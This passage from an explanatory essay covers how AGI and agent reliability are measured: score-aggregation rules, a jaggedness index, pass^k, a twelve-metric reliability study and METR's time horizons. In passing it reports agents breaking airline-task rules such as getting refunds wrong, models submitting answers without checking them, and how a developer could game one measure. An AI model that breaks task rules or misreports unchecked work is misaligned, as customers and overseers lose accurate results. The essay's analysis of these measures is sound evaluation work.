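| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Forgetful | 91 | 79 | 10 |
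| Amnesiac | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, and it ranks the forgetful system first. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. The minimum, or floor, is the lowest score, so the system's higher scores don't affect it.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They say that a system with an AGI score of 90% but no long-term memory storage would be severely limited by a form of amnesia. They advise publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

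The rule for combining scores makes no difference when the pass mark is 100%, because a system can only average 100% by scoring 100% on everything. It does matter when the pass mark is lower. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He thinks long-term memory needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, and that ordinary research and engineering can close the other gaps.

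With ten equally weighted abilities, a system that averages *A*% must score at least (10*A* − 900)% on each, because at worst all its lost marks fall on one ability. An average of 99% guarantees at least 90% on every ability and an average of 95% guarantees at least 50%, but a system averaging 90% could score zero on one. A very high pass mark for the average therefore also sets a minimum for each ability, though that minimum drops by ten points for every point the pass mark is lowered.

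### Fourati's measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a middle way between the average and the minimum. He starts with the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

M_p = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls towards 0 it approaches the geometric mean, at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores more severely, and as *p* goes to minus infinity it approaches the minimum. The exponent therefore controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Fourati doesn't pick one value. He averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1:

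Score = ½ ∫ M_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

The even system from the table would still score 90 under this formula, but the forgetful one would score about 77 and the amnesiac one about 38.

He applied it to the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, using a total of 58% for GPT-5 rather than 57%. GPT-5's score dropped to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. He concludes that the ordinary average overstates how close these models are to general intelligence.

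Zero has no logarithm or negative powers, so Fourati replaces each zero score with a tiny positive number. Without this replacement, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its geometric mean 0 instead of 16%. The 24% figure depends less on the replacement, since shrinking the tiny number towards zero would lower it only to about 22%.

A more serious problem is that the measure gives too much credit for small improvements on a score of zero. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage, where GPT-5 scores zero, and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average would rise from 58% to 61%, but its score on his measure would rise from 24% to about 55%. Such a model would presumably be more useful than GPT-5, but it is hard to believe that a modest memory would close two-fifths of the gap to human level. A company that wanted to show progress on this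 measure would do best to raise each zero slightly.

Fourati supports the 24% by comparing it with harder tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%, both closer to 24% than to the ordinary average of 58%. This is weak evidence, because the percentage on any test depends on how hard its designers made the questions, and easier puzzles would have supported the ordinary average.

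### Jaggedness

People have uneven abilities too, but AI systems are uneven in unfamiliar ways. A model may win medals in mathematics yet miscount the objects in a photograph. Researchers call unevenness relative to the human pattern "jaggedness", so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would be smooth.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. Meredith Ringel Morris, who also led the work on Levels of AGI, and her colleagues at Google DeepMind start by converting each of a model's results into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it is above or below the human average:

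z = (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation

They then clip the z-scores at a limit such as 3 in each direction, so that a vastly superhuman result can't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

J = √[(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²]

Here *N* is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average z-score. The worked example has only two tasks, so *J* is half the gap between the two z-scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition on which people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. On ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of visual puzzles, it scored 41%, compared with a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

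| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual reasoning (z) | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro was better at both and also smoother, because it had improved most where its predecessor was weakest.

The index measures only the spread of a system's scores across tasks, so a system that is two standard deviations worse than people at everything has a *J* of 0. It counts as perfectly smooth even though it is useless. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this and present the index as a companion to measures of ability. A smoothness requirement would therefore be a poor pass mark by itself.

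*J* can also change when the same model is compared with different humans. Morris and colleagues treat the people who took the mathematics competition as experts, while a more general sample took the visual puzzles. Against ordinary adults, both models would almost certainly hit the limit of 3 in mathematics, and their indices would be about 2.0 and 1.3 instead of 1.50 and 0.91. The tests' maximum scores also distort the result. A system that answered every question correctly on both tests would be 2.50 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics but only 1.57 above it on the puzzles. Its *J* would be 0.47, although neither test could detect a weakness in it.

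### A high floor or a high average

Morris and colleagues think a system's weakest ability should determine its level of AGI, with "jaggedness" describing how far its other abilities rise above that level. Burnell and colleagues similarly argue that a system that lags behind people in even one of the paper's ten faculties can't match the generality of human intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues average their scores but also compare intelligence to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts.

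The case for a floor is that abilities work together. Someone who reasons brilliantly but can't remember what she learned this morning will struggle to run a project. Fourati adds that people with extremely uneven abilities usually have a serious impairment, and that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others.

This evidence about people doesn't transfer easily to machines. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and nothing for storing new memories, so a zero in one ability doesn't rule out full marks in another. Even among people, a missing ability doesn't always prevent general intelligence. A profoundly deaf professor would lose most of the ten points for hearing in *A Definition of AGI*, and a strict floor would put her below human level, which is absurd. Burnell and colleagues similarly note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

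The right rule depends largely on how the work uses the abilities. If each task needs only one ability, and the tasks are spread evenly over the ten, the amnesiac system can do nine-tenths of them, and its average of 90 is accurate. If every task needs all ten, it can't do any of them, and its floor of 0 is accurate. Translating a stack of unrelated leaflets is close to the first kind of work. Managing a building site is close to the second, since the manager has to remember last week's deliveries, read the drawings and deal with an angry supplier, often on the same morning. The case for a floor gets stronger as a job's tasks combine more of the abilities.

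The floor has a weakness too, because it falls as the list gets longer. GPT-5 earned 60% of the marks for hearing because it transcribed speech perfectly and had a fairly natural voice, but it scored zero for telling speech sounds apart, keeping a beat and judging music. When Fourati combined the scores for narrower skills like these with a geometric mean, GPT-5's hearing score fell from 60% and its vision score from 40%, both to almost nothing. Many people who can't keep a beat would also score badly on this calculation.

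Lists of practical skills can be much longer than ten. Morris and colleagues mention an American database with 232 work activities and a European one with about 14,000 skills. Everyone's lowest score on the European list would be zero. An average over 14,000 skills has the opposite problem, because losing any one skill, even a critical one, would barely change it.

Someone who wants a floor therefore has to decide how finely to divide the abilities, and can reasonably set different minimums for different ones. Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, proposes grouping tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and scoring a system by its worst result in each. To reach a given level, the system must clear a threshold for every family, and still clear it when testers change the tests slightly. The thresholds can differ, so a bar for legal work could require strong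 memory and no musical ability. Setting the thresholds is the hard part, and Chojecki doesn't do it. Even so, for most pass-or-fail decisions this structure makes more sense than a single average or one floor for everything.

An average is still useful for tracking progress because it rises whenever any ability improves, whereas the minimum rises only when the weakest one does. Both can mislead as warnings of harm, since an AI able to engineer a pandemic or attack a power grid could arrive before AGI, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out. Morris and colleagues still see the minimum as an early warning, because a complex attack needs planning and general knowledge as well as one dangerous skill. They also suspect that systems with uneven abilities will mostly work alongside people who cover for their weaknesses, while systems with more even abilities could replace workers suddenly once they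 become cheap enough. Nobody has yet tested this against employment data, but if they are right, two systems with the same average could affect jobs very differently.

### Whether a human list suits a machine

All these schemes for general intelligence begin with what people can do. Morris and colleagues like cognitive lists because they are short and principled, but warn that starting from human abilities could lead testers to look only at human-like strengths and weaknesses and overlook others that matter. Burnell and colleagues concede that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines already have abilities no person has. For example, models can generate an image directly and take in text as data without seeing it.

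A second difficulty is that a test may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. Raven's Progressive Matrices is a reasoning test in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models did worse than most humans when given the pictures, but scored 15 to 40 points higher, and better than most humans, when given written descriptions of the same problems. Most people see the shapes without effort, so the test measures their reasoning, but for these models it largely measured visual perception. A low score could therefore lead researchers to work on a model's reasoning when the main problem is its vision.

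It is also unclear what good scores on cognitive tests tell us about how well a machine will do practical work. Psychologists have had decades to check how their tests relate to people's lives, but Morris and colleagues note that the equivalent research on AI models is missing. Burnell and colleagues agree that this research still needs to be done, and insist that anyone deploying a system should also test it on the actual job.

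The human list is still useful despite the objection, because any test of whether a machine has a person's range of abilities has to start from that range, and a fixed list at least prevents the machine's maker from choosing only the abilities it has. The objection matters more when someone is deciding whether to rely on the machine. People who design intelligence tests can assume that an adult who solves a problem on Monday will usually be able to solve it on Tuesday, and neither list of ten includes that kind of consistency. Burnell and colleagues treat variation between repeated attempts as a source of uncertainty in a system's scores, but consistency may matter more than several of the faculties to someone who depends on the system.

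## What consistency means and how it is measured

People call an AI system inconsistent when they have noticed quite different faults. Suppose a hotel has a chatbot that answers guests' questions. The manager could complain that it is inconsistent in any of these ways:

- Across runs: ten guests type "When is check-out?", and the chatbot gives only seven of them the right time.
- Across wordings: the chatbot is right whenever a guest types exactly that, but wrong when a guest types "How late can I keep my room?"
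- Across tasks: the chatbot is always right about check-out times and often wrong about room rates.
- Over time: the chatbot does well in March and badly in September.

A system can be consistent in one way but not another. A hotel chatbot that looks up a guest's exact words in a list of stored answers is perfectly consistent across runs, because the same words always bring up the same answer, but it fails if the guest uses a single unexpected word. If the hotel moves check-out from noon to eleven and nobody edits the list, the chatbot will also get worse over time, even though it hasn't changed.

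Researchers who test AI agents mostly use "consistency" to describe performance across repeated runs. They discuss the effects of rewording a prompt under "robustness" and uneven performance across tasks under "jaggedness". Performance over months gets less attention, although engineers in other fields assume that reliability has a time limit. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that evidence of reliability expires when the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no part of the system has broken. A test passed in March is therefore weak evidence of reliability in September if the developer has replaced the model in between.

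### pass@k and pass^k

For a given task, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With eight attempts, the two measures come out as follows:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one of eight succeeds | All eight succeed |
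|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 0.007% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 92% |

A system that succeeds 30% of the time will usually succeed at least once in eight attempts, but it will get all eight right in only about one of every 15,000 sets of eight. Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is the useful measure for a task like Alpöge's proof in Lean, where a program rejects every failed attempt. If every answer goes to a guest, as with a customer-facing chatbot, the useful measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

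Neither means much unless the tester also states *k*. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass^2 of 81% and a pass^20 of 12%. To have a 90% chance of getting all eight attempts right, it would need to succeed on about 98.7% of single attempts.

The formulas apply to one task at a time, so using a system's average success rate over a whole test is a mistake. Suppose two systems average 60% on 100 tasks. One solves the same 60 tasks every time and never solves the other 40, so its pass^8 is 60%. The other has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so its pass^8 is 1.7%. Although their averages are the same, a manager could rely on only the first system, and only for the 60 tasks it solves.

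Real systems fall in between. TinyFish's *what a benchmark score actually contains*, a company newsletter, reports that an agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded on over 60% of tasks in one run of a customer-service test called τ-bench, but on under 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard for the agent, it would have succeeded all eight times on only about 2% of them. A figure near 25% means the agent was dependable on some tasks and erratic or hopeless on others.

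Testers therefore have to repeat each task and estimate pass^k for each one before averaging. If a system succeeds on *c* of *n* runs, the standard estimate of pass^k is the chance that *k* of those runs, picked at random, are all successes. With four successes in five runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 60%, because six of the ten possible pairs contain no failure. Five runs are too few to estimate pass^8 directly.

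The assumption that failures are independent can also be wrong. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their individual success rates gave the wrong rate for the group. A company that takes a majority vote among three copies of one model will get less protection from errors than it would if the copies failed independently.

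### Twelve measures of reliability

The most thorough attempt to measure consistency alongside the other parts of reliability is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, an ICML paper from Princeton University by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They found four recurring concerns in how engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power judge whether to trust a system, and turned these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

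| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task agree on success or failure |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady the cost, time and number of tool calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate when tools fail, divided by the normal rate |
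| | Environment | Success rate when data formats and tool interfaces change, divided by the normal rate |
| | Wording | Success rate with reworded instructions, divided by the normal rate |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds |
| | Discrimination | Whether the agent states higher confidence on its successes than on its failures |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result |
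| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | How mild the consequences are when it does break one |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps, and each has one exact answer. In τ-bench, the agent handles a simulated airline customer's request, such as a refund or a different flight, and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state. The study used only the 26 airline tasks that earlier researchers had checked for errors.

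Each model attempted each task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero. Outputs still vary at that setting because of rounding errors and changes in server load. For the wording metric, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations such as "latest census pls". The researchers also made tool calls fail at random one time in five, and renamed fields and changed date formats in the data the agent received. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the records for broken rules.

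The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average. Rabanser and colleagues suggest treating safety as a hard limit instead. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score. The success rate is not directly included, so an agent with a reliability of 0.70 can fail most of its tasks, as Claude 3 Haiku did on τ-bench, where it solved about a fifth of them.

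### What the tests found

Over just more than two years of model releases, success rates climbed steadily while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistency is easier on τ-bench because the agent has a small set of permitted actions, whereas on the open web a slightly different search can lead it to entirely different pages.

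The researchers' dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* (2026), lets readers compare individual models. The figures below for GAIA come from its *Benchmark* entry on that test, and the others come from *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | Released | GAIA success rate | GAIA outcome consistency | τ-bench success rate | τ-bench outcome consistency |
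|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.84 | 20.5% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 60.3% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 79.5% | 0.83 |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly twice as many GAIA questions as GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency was almost the same. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest and weakest of the 15 models, tied for the highest outcome consistency on GAIA with three models that each answered more than two-thirds of the questions.

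The agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for its mix of actions and 0.53 for their order. Its resource score of 0.61 means that the cost and duration of identical requests typically varied by about half their average, which makes budgeting hard. The dashboard's *Agent* entry on GPT-5.5 shows that the model was much more consistent on τ-bench, with an overall consistency of 0.84 compared with 0.61 on GAIA. A single consistency figure for a model should therefore be reported with the tasks it came from.

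Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well but did less well with rewording. GPT-5.2 solved 27% fewer GAIA tasks when the same requests were worded differently, and GPT-5.5 solved 9% fewer. The wording metric could understate the problem because it compares averages. If rewording made an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, it would still get a perfect score of 1.

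Calibration has clearly improved. On τ-bench it rose from 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.73 for GPT-5.2 and 0.89 for GPT-5.5. Discrimination matters more to someone deciding which answers to check, because a well-calibrated agent with poor discrimination is like a bookkeeper who correctly says that a tenth of the entries are wrong but has little idea which ones. Discrimination is measured as the probability that a randomly chosen success came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The results here are mixed. GPT-5.5 reached 0.72 on τ-bench, up from 0.57 for GPT-5.2, but on GAIA it slipped from 0.80 to 0.76.

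Safety improved most. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its τ-bench runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in about 6%. The most common violation across all the models was getting a charge or refund wrong. If an AI broke a rule in 6% of calls, an airline that handles thousands of calls a day would still have many unhappy customers.

In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed the same 15 models, none released after May. It had no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so its finding about slow progress may or may not hold for them.

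### An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent

To score outcome consistency on one task, Rabanser and colleagues begin with the share of runs that succeed, *p*. The variance of a success-or-failure result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. They divide the variance by this maximum and subtract the result from one:

1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

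The agent's score is the average of this over all tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. One that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, as does one that fails 90% of the time, and one that always fails scores 1.

The researchers designed the measure this way to separate consistency from capability. An agent that always fails at the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random, because people can take over those tasks. But the separation is incomplete, because an agent with an overall success rate of *a* can't score below (2*a* − 1)², however erratic it is. On GAIA, that minimum is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku, which fails at the large majority of tasks, and 0.07 for GPT-5.5.

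This complicates one of the paper's more surprising findings, that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and therefore vary more between runs. That may be true, but smaller models also tend to fail more, and failing every time raises the consistency score. The researchers similarly note that some models were more consistent on harder GAIA questions, probably because they got them wrong every time.

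A measure that counts only successes gives a different picture of progress. With five runs per task, an agent's success rate *a* and outcome consistency *C* are enough to calculate how often two runs of the same task both succeed:

pass^2 = a − (5/16)(1 − C)

On GAIA this comes to about 8% for Claude 3 Haiku, 20% for GPT-5.2 and 50% for GPT-5.5. Outcome consistency barely changed between the two GPT models, but a user who needed two right answers in a row would have noticed a large difference. The paper's finding that reliability has improved little is correct on its own measures, which try to remove the effect of rising success rates. But it does not mean that agents are only as dependable for users as they were in 2024.

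Some of the scores in circulation also predate this formula. An early version of the paper estimated the variance differently and gave 0 to any task on which the runs disagreed even once, so an agent that succeeded in four runs out of five was rated as inconsistent as a coin toss. The researchers corrected the mistake after four readers independently spotted it, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

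### What a threshold has to add

An agent that fails every task every time has perfectly consistent outcomes, so it would pass a minimum score for outcome consistency. A threshold therefore has to measure repeated success, as pass^k does, and specify the number of repetitions. It also needs a rule about individual tasks. An agent that always solves 60 of 100 tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 60%, and whether that is acceptable depends on whether someone can keep the other 40 tasks away from it.

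Repeating the same words is a rather artificial test, since customers phrase the same request in different ways. A tester could draw the wording of each attempt from a set of paraphrases and pass an agent only if it handled all of them. This would test consistency across both runs and wordings, and the hotel's lookup table would fail it immediately.

The threshold also needs a definition of success that covers more than whether the answer is correct. Pan and colleagues would count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and refers the matter to a person. They would count a correct answer as a failure if the system reached it through invalid reasoning. Rewarding an agent for referring requests to a person makes sense, but without a limit on referrals, an agent that referred every request would meet any threshold.

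Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition can't yet apply to AI agents in general, because people disagree about what counts as a failure, an agent may receive almost any request, and the software around it keeps changing. They propose measuring reliability now and working out the formal theory as they go. Pan and colleagues are more confident that the established methods will work for agents if someone first defines the failures and operating conditions.

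The disagreement matters less for a single job. An airline can list the kinds of request it receives, define what counts as a wrong refund, and test the agent again whenever it changes the model or the booking system. That makes a threshold for refunds far easier to write than one for "most cognitive tasks".

### Limits of the study

GAIA and τ-bench cover only a small part of what agents do, and each model ran in just one harness per test, so different software might have produced different scores. The safety results depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which is not fully reliable either. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge these limits and accept that other researchers could reasonably have chosen different metrics. They add that running agents at a temperature of zero may make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that get the best results.

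Small samples are another problem. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 for outcome consistency, but with five runs per task it would average 0.20, because a few runs often agree by luck. The dashboard's τ-bench figures seem to rest on even fewer runs. The success rates of 79.5%, 60.3% and 20.5% all correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 78 runs (three per task), but not out of 130 (five per task). If each task was run three times, the gap between GPT-5.2's outcome consistency of 0.795 and GPT-5.5's 0.829 comes from one extra task on which all three runs agreed.

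The study compares different models rather than retesting the same model over time. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals but have not yet published such results, so their work provides little evidence about consistency over months. The study also has no human baseline for consistency. People typically get more than 90% of GAIA questions right, but the study did not have anyone answer the same question five times. Without that baseline, nobody can say whether an outcome consistency of 0.60 is far below human level or only slightly below it.

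### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections in an appendix. The first is that reliability doesn't need to be measured separately, because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. A model that is right 100% of the time always gets the same result, and it can state complete confidence without ever being wrong.

They accept this for a perfect model but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Of two models with the same success rate, one might always fail on the same tasks, which its users can identify and avoid, while the other fails on different tasks each time. A model can also do well on a test but much worse after small changes to the instructions. They expect models to remain imperfect because researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve.

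The reply is convincing for today's agents, but its last step is weak. Harder tests keep test scores low, but the refund requests from the airline's customers won't get harder. On a fixed job like this, success rates could approach 100%, and the objection becomes stronger as they do. An agent with an average success rate of 60% can have a pass^8 anywhere from 1.7% to 60%, depending on how its failures are distributed across tasks. At 99%, pass^8 must be between 92% and 99%, so measuring it separately adds much less information.

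Even then, the number of repetitions matters. Over 100 attempts per task, an agent that averages 99% could have a pass^100 as low as 37% or as high as 99%. A person who uses the agent twice a week could reasonably ignore the difference, but a company that runs it thousands of times a day could not. High capability makes a separate consistency test redundant only when failures are too rare to matter at the scale at which people use the system.

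### Whether consistency is always desirable

The second objection is that some of the twelve metrics reward behaviour that users don't want. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time would score well for consistency but be useless. An agent that always takes the same steps is easier to audit but may adapt badly when something unexpected blocks its usual route. Training a model to be consistent could also reduce the exploration that helps it find better methods.

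Rabanser and colleagues reply that people can weight the dimensions to suit the job, or leave some out. A team that uses an agent to write and release code may want identical behaviour every time, while a team looking for advertising slogans may want variety. Teams should set the weights, like the rest of the bar, before seeing the results.

Much of the objection disappears once we separate an agent's results from the actions it takes to reach them. A good brainstorming tool gives different ideas on Monday and Tuesday, but its users want useful ideas on both days. It could score low on the consistency of its mix and order of actions and still have a pass^k close to 100%, if success meant producing at least one idea worth pursuing. Variety is therefore a reason to leave the action metrics out of a threshold, but hardly a reason to stop requiring repeated success.

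## Consistency over long tasks

An agent that handles the same refund correctly eight times in a row may fail to finish a week's work, because a long job gives it many more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent closes a firm's annual accounts in 100 steps and gets each step right 99% of the time. If a single wrong step ruins the accounts and the errors are independent, its chance of finishing correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Over 1,000 steps, the chance falls to about one in 23,000. To have a 90% chance over 100 steps, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

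Most jobs are more forgiving than this, because a bookkeeper whose totals don't match can go back and find the mistake. If the agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do any damage, its chance of getting through *n* steps becomes

[1 − 0.01(1 − r)]^n

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
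| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent can improve at long tasks without making fewer errors at each step if it corrects more of them. Correcting nine errors in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many. There is some evidence that agents have improved this way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports on failed runs by two OpenAI models. In 12 of 31 failures, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with only 2 of 32 for o1, a reasoning model from 2024. Half of o1's failures came from giving up early or submitting an answer without checking it, although the tasks it failed were also harder than those GPT-4 failed.

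How many errors an agent repairs depends on the job as well as the agent. Kwa and colleagues found that without unit tests or some other easy check, models often couldn't determine whether their solution was right. A program crash is easier to detect than a wrong figure in a tidy spreadsheet. Some errors, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong client, can't be repaired at all.

### How METR measures a time horizon

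METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, because nobody can count the steps in most real jobs. It chose to measure length because, according to its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

Kwa and colleagues, who work at METR, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. They then went through four steps:

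1. They timed professionals with an average of about five years' experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks with no human timing, the researchers estimated the length.
2. They ran each model about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure, with a pass mark based on human performance.
3. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length.
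4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the 50% time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80%.

The fitted curve is

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *β* is 1.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. According to METR's online results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The parts of a long task must also depend on each other. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

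Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI systems well overall, though the relationship has a notable kink for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Measured in human time, progress has been very fast. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes in 2025. By the spring of 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

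### How often the human testers failed

METR's professionals often failed at the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues count 286 successes in 558 attempts (51%) across the two sets of longer tasks, but an appendix gives the same 286 successes out of about 460 attempts (62%) at the larger set alone. On tasks that take only seconds, people succeeded in 95% of attempts.

By METR's method, the testers as a group had a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task. OpenAI's o3 exceeded that, so someone could claim that AI reached human level at long software tasks in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low because the payment scheme gave testers a reason to guess quickly or drop a task for one that would pay better, and because some testers lacked the right expertise or may have got bored. This explanation is reasonable,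 but it leaves the horizon of well-motivated professionals unknown.

The failures also affect how a horizon should be compared with human performance. Suppose ten professionals attempt a task, four finish it in about 16 hours and six give up. METR would ignore the six and rate it as a 16-hour task. An agent that succeeds in half its runs would beat the professionals' 40% success rate, although neither would be reliable enough for a client who needed the work done. A 50% horizon of 16 hours therefore doesn't mean that the agent is only half as dependable as a person on such tasks. Leaving out the failures also tends to make long tasks look shorter than they are, since people who would have needed longer may have quit. Kwa and colleagues expect this to understate the models' performance.

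The choice of reference group has the opposite effect. METR's testers were new to each project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. On a few real problems in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If those ratios held generally, a 16-hour horizon would equal about one to three hours of work by someone who already knew the project.

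### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, noticed that a very simple rule fitted the first results about as well as METR's curve did. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

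S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

The 50% horizon *h* works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of any task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord argues that this happens because a long task is a chain of smaller ones, all of which must succeed, and agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

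The model is useful for setting a consistency threshold because it converts a 50% horizon, *h*, into a horizon at any other success rate. An agent succeeds with probability *p* on tasks of length *h* × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5).

| Required success rate | Share of the half-life | Length for a 16-hour half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 5 h 9 min |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2 h 26 min |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 14 min |
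| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 83 seconds |

An agent that succeeds half the time at tasks that take two days' work would therefore succeed 99% of the time only at tasks that take about 15 minutes. Ord calculated that, at the seven-month doubling time Kwa and colleagues measured, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

Checking the work along the way could shorten that wait considerably. Suppose a manager splits a 16-hour task into eight two-hour parts and has someone check each part before the agent continues. On Ord's model, the agent gets a part right 92% of the time. If the checker catches every failure and the agent gets one more try at each failed part, with the same chance of success, the agent completes the whole task about 95% of the time instead of 50%. But a second try doesn't help if the agent would fail that part every time.

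### Testing the prediction

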